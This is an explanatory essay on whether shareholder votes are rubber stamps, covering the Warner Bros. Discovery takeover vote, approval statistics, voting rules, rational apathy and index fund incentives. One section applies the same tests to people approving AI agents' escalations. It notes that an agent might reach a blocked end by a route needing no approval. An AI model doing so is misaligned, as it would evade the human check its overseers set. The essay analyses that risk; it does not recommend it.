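# Shareholder votes as rubber stamps, and what they imply for human approval of AI agents' decisions

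## What shareholders must approve, and what would make a vote a rubber stamp

Under company law, a board of directors must win a vote of the shareholders, the people and funds that own the company, before it can take certain decisions. These are reserved decisions, meaning that the person or body running things may not take them without someone else's approval. Shareholders approve nearly everything that boards put to them, which is why many people regard the votes as rubber stamps. A similar worry has arisen about people who approve the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and stop at certain points to ask for permission.

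### One merger, from the board to the count

On 27 February 2026 the board of Warner Bros. Discovery, the American media company that owned HBO and CNN, unanimously agreed to sell the company to a rival, Paramount Skydance, for $31 in cash per share. The sale also needed shareholders' approval. A month later the company mailed them a proxy statement, the document that explains what is on the ballot. The merger would go ahead only if the holders of a majority of all the company's shares voted for it (Warner Bros. Discovery, 2026). There were 2,506,768,389 shares, so that meant a little over 1.25 billion votes. The board recommended voting for the merger and for the only other item, an advisory proposal on what the company's executives would receive because of the merger.

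Warner Bros. Discovery's shareholders approved its takeover by Paramount at an online meeting on 23 April that lasted nine minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warner Bros. shareholders approve controversial $111-billion Paramount takeover* (2026). Stelter (2026), in *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount takeover*, called the meeting "pro forma". Shareholders cast more than 1.7 billion votes for the merger and roughly 16.3 million against it, according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026). The votes in favour made up about 99% of the votes for or against, and represented about 68% of all shares. On 6 October, Weaver (2026) reported in *Paramount acquires Warner Bros* that Paramount had acquired the company.

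The same voters who gave what looked like a clear rubber stamp also rejected the executives' package that morning by more than four to one, with 307.7 million votes for and over 1.4 billion against.

### Who runs a company, and what the law reserves

The board runs the company, with managers whom it appoints. *Shareholder Voting in Proxy Contests for Corporate Control* (Thomas and Tricker, 2017), a review of the American evidence, calls the board's right to manage the company a central tenet of American corporate law. Shareholders who dislike the results can sell their shares, sue, or vote where the law gives them a vote. Under state law, they elect all or much of the board every year. They must also approve a merger, a sale of substantially all the company's assets, and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. *Does Shareholder Voting Matter?* (Mason, Rodrigues and colleagues,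 2018) adds the decision to dissolve the company.

In a takeover, state law gives a vote to the shareholders of the company being sold but not to the buyer's shareholders, however large the purchase. New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules generally require a listed company to get its shareholders' approval before issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares. This requirement covers large purchases paid for in shares, but not purchases paid for in cash.

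British law has traditionally reserved more decisions for shareholders than American law. Becht's *How Much Shareholder Voting Do we Really Need?* calls the American system "strong delegation" and the British one "moderate delegation". Shareholders in both countries appoint the board, approve fundamental changes to the company's constitution and decide whether to dissolve it. Becht says British shareholders also had a veto over executive pay, new share issues, voluntary delisting, deals between the company and its insiders, and large acquisitions and disposals. Under the listing rules in the period he studied, 1992 to 2010, an acquisition needed a vote if it exceeded 25% of the buyer's size on any of several measures, such as the price paid relative to the buyer's market value. The difference on pay has narrowed, because American shareholders now have an advisory vote on it.

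Thomas and Tricker set out three theories of why some decisions are reserved for shareholders. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of law and economics, argue that no contract can foresee every decision a company will face, so someone must have discretion over the rest. Shareholders have the best incentives to use it well because most of the marginal gains and losses fall on them. Michael Jensen and William Meckling treat the board as the shareholders' agent. Any agent is tempted to extract private benefits, and voting is one way for shareholders to monitor the board. Paul Edelman and Thomas himself focus on the share price. A lender knows what interest to expect, but a shareholder can count on a return only by selling at the market price. Shareholders therefore have reason to vote down a merger that would lower that price, or to hold out until the buyer offers more.

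The agency argument seems to explain the contents of the list best. A board that chose its own members would be accountable to nobody, and a large share issue can give new owners control of the company. In a sale, directors and executives may personally gain or lose a lot. David Zaslav, Warner's chief executive, signed the notice that invited shareholders to the merger vote. The Los Angeles Times reported that he stood to receive cash, stock and options worth more than $550 million if the merger closed, and that the total could reach $887 million with the company also paying his tax bill. This doesn't show that the sale was a bad one, but it does show why the law would require more than his approval, or that of a board he sits close to.

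The law keeps the list of required votes short and leaves ordinary business to the board, because a vote takes time, costs money and makes the company's plans uncertain until the votes are counted.

### How the voting works

Few shareholders attend meetings. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. Warner's shareholders could do this online, by telephone or by post, and could change their votes until the meeting. Delaware, where Warner was incorporated, requires companies to give shareholders at least 20 days' notice of a merger meeting and to include the agreement or a summary of it, according to Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024).

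Shareholders who marked no choice could still affect the result. If a Warner shareholder signed the proxy card but left the boxes blank, the shares were voted as the board recommended. If a shareholder held shares through a bank or broker and sent no instructions, the shares were not voted, which on the merger had the same effect as a vote against.

Shares change hands constantly, so the board sets a record date, and whoever owns shares on that date can vote. For the Warner merger it was 20 March, almost five weeks before the meeting. Someone who sold all their shares the following week could still vote on the merger despite having no stake in the company, while the buyer could not vote those shares.

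Shareholder votes also differ in whether they are binding. The merger vote was binding, so the merger could not have gone ahead without a majority. The vote on the executives' package was advisory, so shareholders could express their opinion but the board could pay anyway. In June, shareholders rejected another package, Zaslav's $165 million in pay for 2025, and that vote was also non-binding (Manfredi, 2026, *Warner Bros. Shareholders Reject David Zaslav's $165 Million Pay Package for 2025*).

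The last technicality is the voting base, the total used to calculate the percentage of votes in favour. For example, a company might have 1,000 shares outstanding (issued and held by investors). Holders of 700 shares send in proxies, with 340 shares for a proposal, 300 against and 60 abstaining. Holders of the other 300 don't vote. The proposal needs more than half of the voting base to pass.

| Voting base | Shares in the base | In favour | Result |
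|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast for or against | 640 | 53.1% | Passes |
| Shares represented at the meeting | 700 | 48.6% | Fails |
| Shares outstanding | 1,000 | 34.0% | Fails |

Warner used two of these bases on the same day. The merger needed a majority of the shares outstanding, as the Delaware Code requires. The advisory vote needed a majority of the shares represented at the meeting, so an abstention counted against the package, while shares not represented had no effect.

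A percentage can therefore mislead if its base isn't given. At a small British company's annual meeting in June 2026, the resolution to receive the annual report passed with exactly 100% of the votes cast, according to Aura Renewable Acquisitions' *Result of AGM* (2026). Only 22.17% of the company's shares had voted, so the resolution would have failed if it had needed a majority of shares outstanding.

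Some rules make defeat almost impossible. Many American companies elect directors by plurality, which means that the candidates with the most votes win. If there are only as many candidates as seats, a few votes are enough to elect each of them. The Block's *Solana treasury firm SkyAI keeps board after shareholder protest* (2026) describes an election in which each of five directors received between 6.9 million and 9.2 million votes, while holders of between 18.4 million and 20.7 million shares withheld theirs. All five kept their seats because withheld votes did not count against them. At the same meeting, shareholders defeated the company's plan to pay staff in shares by 22.5 million votes to 5 million. They were evidently willing to vote no, but the plurality rule gave their opposition to the directors no effect.

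### Two tests for a rubber stamp

An approval is a rubber stamp if it fails two tests: detection (whether the approver would have refused a bad proposal) and deterrence (whether the prospect of refusal changes what the proposer puts forward). Such an approval makes no difference to the quality of decisions, though it may still have legal effects.

The vote count alone can't answer either question. Suppose a board makes 100 proposals and shareholders approve 98, an approval rate of 98%. The test of detection depends instead on the detection rate, the share of bad proposals that shareholders refuse. If only two of the 100 were bad, shareholders may have caught both, but if 20 were bad, they caught at most two, a detection rate of at most 10%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how good the proposals were, which the people who count votes do not record.

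The Warner merger shows how hard it can be to tell whether shareholders exercised judgement. The price was 147% above where the shares had stood before the first press reports of a Paramount bid, so a shareholder would probably have voted for the sale whether or not they had read the merger documents. Shareholders also rejected a pay package on the same ballot, which is better evidence of judgement because shareholders who approve everything would have passed both. But two weeks before the meeting, Bloomberg's *Warner Bros. Investors Should Back Sale, Not CEO's Pay, ISS Says* (2026) reported that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that sells voting recommendations to large investors, had advised its clients to back the sale and oppose the package. The votes may reflect the judgement of thousands of investors or, to a considerable extent, that of ISS.

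Shareholders do sometimes refuse a merger. In October 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific, a data-centre company, voted down a $9 billion takeover by CoreWeave that their board had agreed to, and the company terminated the agreement the same day. Core Scientific's shares rose 6% after the vote, according to Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025). CoreWeave had offered to pay in its own shares, and investors thought the price too low. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an activist shareholder, Two Seas Capital, had campaigned against the deal and that ISS had recommended voting against it. The vote stopped a proposal that many shareholders judged bad, but one case doesn't show that shareholders usually detect such proposals.

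Deterrence is harder to observe because it works before anyone votes. Warner's board had agreed to sell the studio and HBO to Netflix, and Paramount responded with a hostile bid for the whole company. In February 2026 Paramount began asking Warner's shareholders to vote against the Netflix merger at a meeting due on 20 March (Paramount, 2026). Ten days after Paramount began this campaign, the board accepted a higher offer from Paramount and cancelled the meeting. Fox Business' *Warner Bros Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* reports that Paramount's valuation of the company rose from $108 billion to $111 billion. The threat of a lost vote may have helped, but it was one of several pressures in an open auction, and the board might well have taken the better offer even if no vote had been due.

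A changed proposal is not always a better one. In 1989 Time Inc. planned to merge with Warner Communications by issuing so many shares that Time's shareholders would have had to approve the deal. When a hostile bidder for Time appeared, Time's managers switched to a cash offer, financed partly with debt, which needed no vote. According to Mason and colleagues, the prospect of a vote led the managers to restructure the deal so that shareholders could not vote it down.

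A vote can deter a bad deal even when the voters would not detect one. Suppose a company is worth $30 a share, and a buyer offers its board $22 a share plus comfortable jobs for the directors. The directors think there is a one-in-four chance that shareholders would refuse, and they would lose their seats after a public refusal, so they hold out for $30. The shareholders approve that price without reading any of the documents, and would have approved $22 just as readily. The vote still gained them $8 a share, because the directors thought they might refuse the lower offer.

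In this example, the vote deters directors only because they have a false belief about what shareholders would do. A board that saw shareholders approve one poor proposal after another would presumably correct that belief. Shareholders who don't detect poor proposals can therefore deter them only while boards are unsure how shareholders would vote, although an occasional refusal like Core Scientific's could keep boards unsure for a long time.

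Shareholders can also be free to vote no without visibly restraining the board. Warner's shareholders rejected the merger payments by a wide margin, but the board had proposed them knowing that there would be a vote and that it could make the payments regardless of the result. Perhaps the board would have proposed even larger payments without the vote, but that kind of restraint is hard to see.

### The same question for an AI agent

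Both tests apply to an AI agent that must ask a human before certain steps. Such an agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its developer or user can require approval for some steps, such as deleting data or spending money. Stopping to ask for that approval is called an escalation. The person who answers is in something like the shareholder's position, since the agent has done the work and worded the request. A long run of approvals may mean that the requests were sound or that nobody read them. Detection depends on whether that person would have refused a harmful command, and deterrence on whether the need to ask leads the agent, or the people who train and configure it, to choose a different step. As with Time's switch to cash, that step may be worse if the agent can reach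 the same end without asking.

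## How often management's proposals pass

Two percentages measure how readily shareholders back what boards propose, and people often confuse them. The approval rate is the share of proposals that pass, while average support is the share of votes cast in favour, averaged across proposals. If ten proposals each win 60% of the votes and pass, average support is 60% and the approval rate is 100%.

### The 2026 season

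In the first half of 2026, when most American companies held their annual meetings, candidates for the boards of Russell 3000 companies won just over 95% of the votes cast on average. The Russell 3000 is an index of roughly the 3,000 largest listed American companies. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) counted 50 candidates who got less than half of the votes, down from 57 in 2025 and 64 in 2024. Even if only three directors stood at each of the 2,179 companies that held a vote on executive pay, those 50 would be less than 1% of all candidates.

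Some of those 50 kept their seats. Kumar and McGowan (2026) found in *Director Elections* that 25 candidates had received less than half of the votes by mid-May, and only 10 of them were not elected. Those 10 served on boards that require a majority. The other 15 presumably stood under the plurality rule that kept SkyAI's directors in place.

Shareholders supported some directors less than others. Average support was above 95% for the chairs of audit committees but 90.9% for the chairs of nominating and governance committees, who oversee the choice of directors. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore think investors use these votes to complain about the board as a whole, not necessarily about the individual chair.

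Average support in say-on-pay votes, which are advisory votes on executives' pay, was 92%, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Boards lost 19 of the 2,179 votes, or 0.9%, compared with 25 in 2025 and 27 in 2024. They won 410 with between 70% and 90% support.

Approval rates don't track average support when boards propose changes to the company's charter. In the table, the numbers of pay votes and defeats come from Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, and everything else comes from Cooley or is calculated from its percentages.

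| Management proposal, first half of 2026 | Proposals | Average support | Approval rate | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 2,179 | 92% | 99.1% | 19 |
| Shielding officers from some claims for damages | 53 | 66% | 87% | about 7 |
| Putting every director up for election every year | 31 | 79% | 68% | about 10 |
| Ending supermajority requirements | 47 | 77% | 57% | about 20 |

Proposals to protect officers had the lowest average support in the table, yet boards won most of those votes. Proposals to end supermajority requirements had more support but failed far more often. A supermajority requirement means that certain changes need more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds of all shares, and an amendment to remove the requirement often has to meet a similar threshold.

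All but one of the 47 proposals to end these requirements won a majority of all outstanding shares. So in about 19 of the 20 defeats, holders of more than half the shares had voted with the board, and it would be odd to count those defeats as shareholders opposing management.

### The longer record

*Management (of) Proposals* (Babenko, Choi and Sen, 2022) examined 26,981 management proposals at 5,316 American companies between 2003 and 2015. Shareholders approved 97.0% of them and rejected about 810.

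The 97% figure leaves out most routine business. Babenko and colleagues excluded director elections, auditor appointments, approval of accounts, and motions to adjourn the meeting. They also excluded say-on-pay votes from 2010, when a new law made them compulsory, as well as contested elections and companies with more than one class of shares. The remaining proposals were mostly pay plans, share issues, governance changes, and strategic decisions such as mergers. The pay plans include equity plans, which let a company pay its staff in shares. The overall approval rate would presumably be higher if director elections and auditor appointments were included.

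For 1994 to 2003, the economists Maug and Rydqvist reported an approval rate of 98.5%. The share of proposals that failed later doubled, from 1.5% to 3.0%, and Babenko and colleagues suggest that voting may have become more contested. A change in the rules could explain part of the difference. Before 2003, brokers could vote on share issues of up to 5% of the company without instructions from the clients whose shares they voted, and many equity plans fell under that limit. Babenko and colleagues say brokers were easy for managers to lobby. Without those votes, some plans could have failed even if no investor had changed their mind.

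The approval rate also depended on the company's voting rules. It was 91.7% where the voting base was all outstanding shares and 82.2% where a proposal needed a supermajority. It was 89.3% for governance proposals, many of which were probably charter changes that faced high thresholds, like the ones in the table above.

About a quarter of the proposals, 6,573, used outstanding shares as the base. These figures imply that this group accounts for roughly 550 of the 810 defeats, and that 98.7% of the other proposals passed.

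More proposals can fail under the stricter count even if opposition is no higher, because that count includes shares that nobody voted. Average support was 74.4% where all outstanding shares counted and 86.8% elsewhere. On average, only 87.6% of a company's shares were represented at the meeting, and 86.8% of 87.6% is 76%. Unvoted shares could therefore account for most of the gap, although the proposals in the two groups also differed in subject.

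Withdrawals make management's record look slightly better than it was. Boards withdrew another 2,281 proposals, including some with undisclosed results. Nearly half were placeholders such as "other business", which companies drop when there is none. If all of the remaining 1,234 or so would have been defeated, the approval rate would fall from 97% to about 93%. That is a lower limit, since boards also withdraw proposals for other reasons. Management also won far more of the very close votes than it lost, which is related to its control over the ballot.

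### Mergers

Shareholders almost always approve mergers, even though unvoted shares usually count against the deal. Gatti (2017), in *The Case for Speeding the Merger Process*, looked at 907 votes by shareholders of Russell 3000 companies that had agreed to be bought between 2006 and 2015. Roughly 1% of the votes, or about nine, failed. He also had the margins for 392 votes from 2010 to 2015, and most were wide even as a percentage of all outstanding shares.

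Gatti found no correlation between the level of approval and the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeds the target's earlier value. If shareholders were weighing each price, we would expect more of them to vote for offers with higher premiums. But there could also be no correlation if boards brought only adequately priced deals to a vote, which is close to Gatti's own interpretation.

Shareholders who vote on a merger often bought their shares after the board agreed to the sale. Hedge funds known as merger arbitrageurs buy once the deal is announced, usually a little below the agreed price, and profit if it closes. According to *Understanding the (Ir)relevance of Shareholder Votes on M&A Deals*, they sometimes buy 40% or 50% of the target's shares before the vote, which makes approval more likely. Part of the high approval rate may therefore come from long-term owners selling to funds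 that want the merger to close. Some of those owners may have disliked the deal, but once they sold they had no reason to oppose it.

Opposition has also grown since the period Gatti studied, when activist investors almost never campaigned against a pending merger. Diligent Market Intelligence's *Deals in Dispute* (2026) covers nearly 300 activist demands opposing the sale of American companies since 2015, and the activists' success rate in 2025 was the highest since 2018. A buyer may also respond to a campaign by raising its price to win shareholders over, and if they then approve the merger, it counts as one more approval even though the campaign changed the outcome.

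A board can also fail to get the merger it wants without losing a vote. In May 2022 the board of Spirit Airlines urged shareholders to accept an offer from Frontier, another low-cost airline, over a much higher one from JetBlue, arguing that regulators would probably stop the JetBlue deal. In July Spirit and Frontier called off their merger, which left Spirit's shareholders free to accept JetBlue's offer. A count of rejected mergers would not include this case. The abandoned merger was not obviously a bad proposal, either. Lin and Ricks (2026), in *How Deals Die*, note that the board's warning proved right when the Department of Justice had the JetBlue acquisition blocked in court in early 2024.

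### Proposals from other shareholders

Shareholders reject nearly all proposals from other shareholders. Between July 2025 and June 2026, they voted on 334 proposals filed under Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that lets shareholders put their proposals on a company's ballot. They approved 13, or 3.9%, according to McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues (2026), in *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. The approval rate was 6.9% a year earlier and 8.3% the year before that.

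Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted more majorities in the first half of 2026, 30 in 398 votes. The two counts evidently cover different proposals, since McCarthy and colleagues list four shareholder proposals for yearly election of all directors and Marchis-Mouren and Lapore list eight. By either count, more than nine in ten shareholder proposals failed.

Complete deference to the board would produce the same contrast between 97% for management's proposals and 4% for shareholders' proposals. Boards usually oppose shareholder proposals, so someone who always followed the board's advice, without reading anything, would approve nearly all of management's proposals and reject nearly all of the others. The fact that shareholders reject some proposals therefore doesn't show that they judge proposals on their merits.

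Cases where a board and a shareholder ask for the same thing provide better evidence of judgement. In 2026, proposals to put all directors up for election every year won similar average support whether they came from shareholders (82%) or boards (79%). All eight shareholder proposals passed, compared with about two-thirds of the boards', probably because shareholder proposals are usually advisory and need only a simple majority, while a board's proposal to amend the charter often has to clear a higher threshold.

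All 13 proposals that passed in McCarthy and colleagues' count concerned governance, and all 170 on social, environmental, pay and business matters failed. Average support was 31.2% for governance proposals, 11.2% for environmental ones and 9.6% for social ones. Shareholders as a group therefore do more than follow the board. It is harder to tell whether they study individual proposals, because a fund could produce the same pattern by applying a fixed policy to each subject.

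### What boards do after a defeat

A binding defeat ends the matter, as it did for Core Scientific's sale to CoreWeave. After an advisory defeat the board has a choice.

Five companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost their pay votes in 2026, and another 17 won with less than 70% support. In *2026 Say-on-Pay Results*, Maister and Sparling (2026) found an outsized award of shares in all five rejected packages. Two of these packages contained awards of about $50 million and $60 million that depended entirely on performance, so linking the money to results was not enough to satisfy shareholders.

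Few boards can ignore such a result. Investors expect the next proxy statement to explain how the board responded. Kumar and McGowan say that, in practice, support between 50% and 70% often matters as much as a defeat. If investors think the board has not dealt with their complaint, the directors on its pay committee may lose support at their next election. That risk gives the advisory vote some force, although very few directors lose.

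McCarthy and colleagues report that companies responded to adverse pay votes by talking extensively with investors, and that nearly all of them won more than 80% support the following season. Some probably regained support because their boards corrected a mistake. But a company that loses a vote over a single huge award will often not make another one the next year, so support could recover even if the board did nothing. Comparing boards that responded with boards that didn't would help separate the two explanations, but hardly any boards fail to respond.

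Boards are less responsive when shareholders pass a proposal of their own. Babenko and colleagues cite an estimate from 2010 that boards carried out only 31% of such proposals. That year, shareholders of Alaska Air Group, an American airline company, approved a proposal to let them make decisions by written consent, without a meeting. In 2011 the board put forward a similar proposal and recommended voting against it. Babenko and colleagues suspect the board hoped for lower support the second time.

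### Approval by insiders

All these figures count shares, not people, so a founder or a few executives with large holdings can decide a vote. Since 2024, 26 companies have asked shareholders to approve moving their legal home from Delaware to Nevada or Texas. The approval rate was 88%, a little below the usual level.

Nearly 70% of those companies had a controlling shareholder or a large block of votes in insiders' hands. Assuming that insiders cast all their votes in favour, Cooley estimated that average support among the other shareholders was 43%. It was 55% at companies without a controlling shareholder and 30% at companies with one. Large funds also opposed most of the proposals to move to Nevada in 2024 and 2025. BlackRock supported 25% of them, Vanguard 17% and State Street none.

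At the controlled companies, the people who wanted the move often held enough votes to approve it themselves, so the approval rate at these companies is almost no evidence of whether independent shareholders would have rejected it.

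## Why most shareholders do not study what they vote on

Shareholders with no ties to management can approve a bad proposal simply because finding out that it was bad would have cost them more than it was worth. Suppose someone owns $50,000 of shares in a large company, and the board proposes a merger that would cut their value by 2%. By studying the documents and voting no, this shareholder could save $1,000, but only if the vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. With many thousands of other voters, the chance of that might be 1 in 100,000. Studying pays only if:

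chance of being pivotal × loss avoided on the holding > cost of study

Suppose reading the voting documents gives a shareholder a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, and the change would be worth $1,000 to them. The expected gain from reading is one cent. If the reading takes two hours and the shareholder values that time at $40 an hour, it costs $80. Not reading the documents for this reason is called rational apathy.

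The one-cent estimate is too high, because it holds only if the merger is bad and study would reveal it. If only one proposal in 20 is bad and the shareholder can't tell in advance which one, the expected gain from studying a proposal falls to a twentieth of a cent.

A shareholder with a larger holding has more to lose from a bad decision and a better chance of casting the deciding vote. If that chance grows in proportion to the holding, someone with $5 million of shares has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving $100,000. The expected gain is $100, slightly more than the $80 cost of the reading. Few individuals own that much of one company, but large funds and merger arbitrageurs often do.

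### From elections to companies

The idea came from the study of elections. The economist Anthony Downs pointed out in 1957 that one ballot almost never decides an election, so even a small cost of voting should keep people at home. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put the decision into a formula in 1968, which Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, apply to shareholders:

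U = P × B − C + D

P is the chance that one vote decides the outcome, B is what the voter gains if the preferred side wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is any satisfaction from voting itself. People vote if U, the overall benefit, is positive. Dropping D and replacing the cost of voting with the cost of study gives the shareholder's calculation above.

In their 1983 article *Voting in Corporate Law*, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that a shareholder who doesn't expect to decide the vote has too little incentive to study it. Robert Clark's 1986 textbook *Corporate Law* discusses a related problem, free riding, which means benefiting from work that someone else pays for. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) call Clark's discussion a classic in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*.

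Free riding can discourage study even when a shareholder is certain to cast the deciding vote. Suppose someone owns 1% of a company worth $500 million and knows that the other votes will split evenly. For $150,000 in legal and valuation fees, this shareholder could discover that a proposal would destroy 2% of the company's value, or $10 million. But the shareholder would save only $100,000 of that, so the study isn't worth paying for. The other $9.9 million would be saved for shareholders who paid nothing, and each of them might also be waiting for someone else to pay.

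The two problems have different remedies. If a newspaper published the study for free, nobody would need to pay for it, but the owner of $50,000 of shares would still have no financial reason to spend an hour reading it. Someone who alone approves an AI agent's requests decides the outcome every time, so a tiny chance of affecting it can't explain any carelessness.

### What small shareholders do

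Brav and colleagues tested the voting formula on records from Broadridge, a company that handles proxy voting for brokers. The records cover 46 million anonymised accounts at 17,937 American shareholder meetings from 2015 to 2017. Nearly all the accounts belonged to retail shareholders, who are people investing their own money. Together, retail shareholders owned 26% of the average company.

Most retail shareholders didn't vote. At the average meeting, 11% of retail accounts voted, and they held 32% of retail-owned shares. Shareholders overall voted 79% of shares, because many funds are effectively obliged to vote. Only about 7 million of the 46 million retail accounts voted at all in three years.

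Accounts with more at stake were more likely to vote. Turnout rose from 3% in the smallest fifth of accounts by value to 15% in the largest fifth. For the same meeting, shareholders with twice the holding were 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote. Retail shareholders also voted 46% of their shares on mergers, more than on any other kind of proposal.

Many shareholders stop voting when it becomes less convenient. Some companies stopped mailing full voting materials and sent a one-page notice instead, and shareholders who received only the notice could no longer vote by mail or telephone. Brav and colleagues compared the previous year's voters at companies that switched with those at companies that didn't. The switch reduced turnout by 45 percentage points among people who had voted by mail or telephone, but made no difference among those who had voted online. If having to use a website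 deters so many people who voted a year earlier, few shareholders are likely to spend hours studying a merger agreement.

The financial part of the formula can't explain everyone who voted. Shareholders who owned less than a billionth of a company still voted 2.7% of the time. Some voted at companies where a single institution owned more than half the shares, so their votes could not have changed the result. Brav and colleagues think such people get some satisfaction from voting, the D in the formula. Shareholder turnout was higher in counties with higher turnout in the 2016 presidential election, which fits that explanation. But shareholders who like voting may still not want to read about what they are voting on.

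About 42% of accounts that voted opposed the board on at least one item at an annual meeting. The average account voted against the board's recommendation 14.5% of the time, and this rose by 1.6 percentage points when the company's share returns were one standard deviation below average. Brav and colleagues conclude that retail shareholders monitor companies. These figures are weaker evidence that shareholders study proposals, because they can see a bad year's return on a brokerage statement without opening the proxy statement. A shareholder who votes no after a bad year may punish a poor board, but will not necessarily distinguish a good merger from a bad one.

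Retail votes together changed the results of some proposals, even though hardly any single vote did. Brav and colleagues recalculated the results of the less routine proposals, leaving out director elections and votes that needed a percentage of all outstanding shares. If no retail shareholder had voted, 122 proposals that passed would have failed, and 39 that failed would have passed.

Unhappy shareholders can also sell. Accounts that voted against management, especially against directors, were less likely to still own the shares a year later. Selling takes far less time than studying a proposal, but it doesn't help if the share price has already fallen on bad news.

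### The index fund's share of the gain

An index fund buys the shares in a market index instead of choosing companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, together vote about a quarter of the shares at S&P 500 companies, so their votes often decide the outcome.

A fund might hold $1 billion of one company's stock and have a one-in-ten chance of deciding a vote. Preventing a 2% loss would save its investors $20 million, so the expected gain is $2 million, and a $100,000 study would be worth it to them. But the fund's manager pays for the study out of its fees and keeps only the extra fees on any gain. If those fees are 1% of the gain, the manager can expect $20,000, so a $100,000 study would lose it money.

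The 1% comes from an example by Bebchuk and Hirst. A manager charges 0.1% of the fund's assets each year, so preserving or adding $1 million of value brings it another $1,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $10,000 today, or 1% of the gain. The manager would therefore stop spending once another dollar of work added less than $100 to the portfolio, although the fund's investors would want it to continue until another dollar added only $1.

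Competition between index funds does not give managers a reason to study votes more closely. If one manager's work raises a company's value, rival funds that track the same index gain just as much without paying for that work, because they own the same shares. Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that managers have reasons to defer to boards, including business ties with the companies and fear of a backlash against their power.

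Other scholars think this underrates the advantage of size. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the largest managers manage so much money that even low fees give them better incentives than most other shareholders have. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon add that index funds compete with active funds, which pick their shares, and that by improving companies generally, index funds can reduce the advantage active funds get from picking well. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that whatever index funds do, some active managers will beat the index by owning more of the companies that do best.

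A manager's size helps most when the same question comes up at many companies. BlackRock held at least $1 billion of shares in each of 448 S&P 500 companies in 2019. Suppose a manager with 500 holdings of $1 billion each could pay $400,000 for a study of whether yearly elections for every director raise a company's value. If applying the answer added 0.01% to each holding, the total gain would be $50 million, and the manager's 1% would be $500,000, more than the study cost. The same 0.01% gain at a single company would bring the manager only $1,000, which would not pay for much work on a merger price or an unusual pay award. Managers therefore have more reason to write good general policies than to examine individual proposals.

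Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the largest managers have meaningful incentives to do some work, but claim that these managers do less than their own investors would want. Kahan and Rock instead compare the managers with other shareholders, so both views could be right.

Bebchuk and Hirst also estimated how much time the three managers spent on stewardship, which includes monitoring companies, voting and talking to boards. They assumed that each stewardship employee cost $300,000 a year, worked 250 days a year solely on stewardship, and spent three-quarters of that time on American companies.

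| 2019 estimates | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies held worldwide | 11,246 | 13,225 | 12,191 |
| Stewardship cost as a share of fees and expenses | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Working days per American company | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The time was probably not spread evenly, and many ballots contain only routine items that need little work. The managers had also been hiring, and BlackRock's team grew from 20 people in 2014 to 33 in 2017. Still, the staff could have examined only a small fraction of these companies closely. Many institutions buy voting recommendations instead of doing the work themselves.

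### Which investors open the documents

A vote doesn't show whether the voter read anything, so Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry (2019), in *Investors’ Attention to Corporate Governance*, looked at which documents investors opened. American companies file their proxy statements on EDGAR, a public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC has released logs of visits to the database. The logs hide part of each visitor's internet address, but large investors often own whole blocks of addresses, so the researchers could identify 89 families of mutual funds.

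They examined 7,993 meetings at 1,565 companies between 2011 and 2017. For each meeting, they counted how often a fund family opened the proxy statement, along with any other company filings that the same computer opened that day. The count began 30 days before the company released its proxy statement and ended on the day of the meeting. Before Apple's 2015 meeting, for example, Vanguard made an occasional request more than two months ahead, then eight requests 15 days before the meeting and five more a week later.

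In the February 2019 draft of the study, the five largest fund families opened the proxy statements of 29% of the companies they owned. In a given year, 5% of the companies were looked at by none of the 89 families, 17% by only one, and 6% by more than ten.

Fund families did more research on companies where they had more money at stake. A holding one standard deviation larger was associated with 178% more research. Fund families also did 7.4% less research on companies that held their meetings in the busy spring season, when staff have thousands of ballots to handle. Both results fit the idea that investors weigh the benefit of research against the time and effort it takes.

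Fund families with more of their assets in index funds did less research, as Bebchuk and Hirst would predict, but the difference was only 6.2% for each standard deviation in the index share. Their argument may still hold. Managers of active funds are also paid through fees and keep only part of any gain, so both kinds of manager could be doing much less than their investors would want.

The logs are an imperfect measure of study. Funds can read the same documents on company websites or through data services such as Bloomberg, so the 29% may be too low. But someone who opens a proxy statement may read only a page of it. Still, families that did more research were more likely to disagree with ISS on controversial proposals, which suggests that the reading sometimes affected the vote.

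How much research shareholders do may also affect companies. In the version published in 2021, Iliev and colleagues used the drop in attention during the busy season to estimate this effect. More research led to a 14.8% fall in capital spending and a 19.7% fall in mergers and acquisitions, according to *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance*, a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school where Lowry works. Companies also paid more to shareholders. Shareholders would welcome these changes if managers had been wasting money, but some of the cancelled projects could have been good.

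Some investment managers can choose whether to vote. Iliev and Lowry (2026), in *Optional Shareholder Voting*, find that these managers cast fewer votes at smaller companies, but when they do vote there, they oppose management more often. Some seem to vote for other reasons, such as showing a company's management that they are friendly.

### Standing instructions to follow the board

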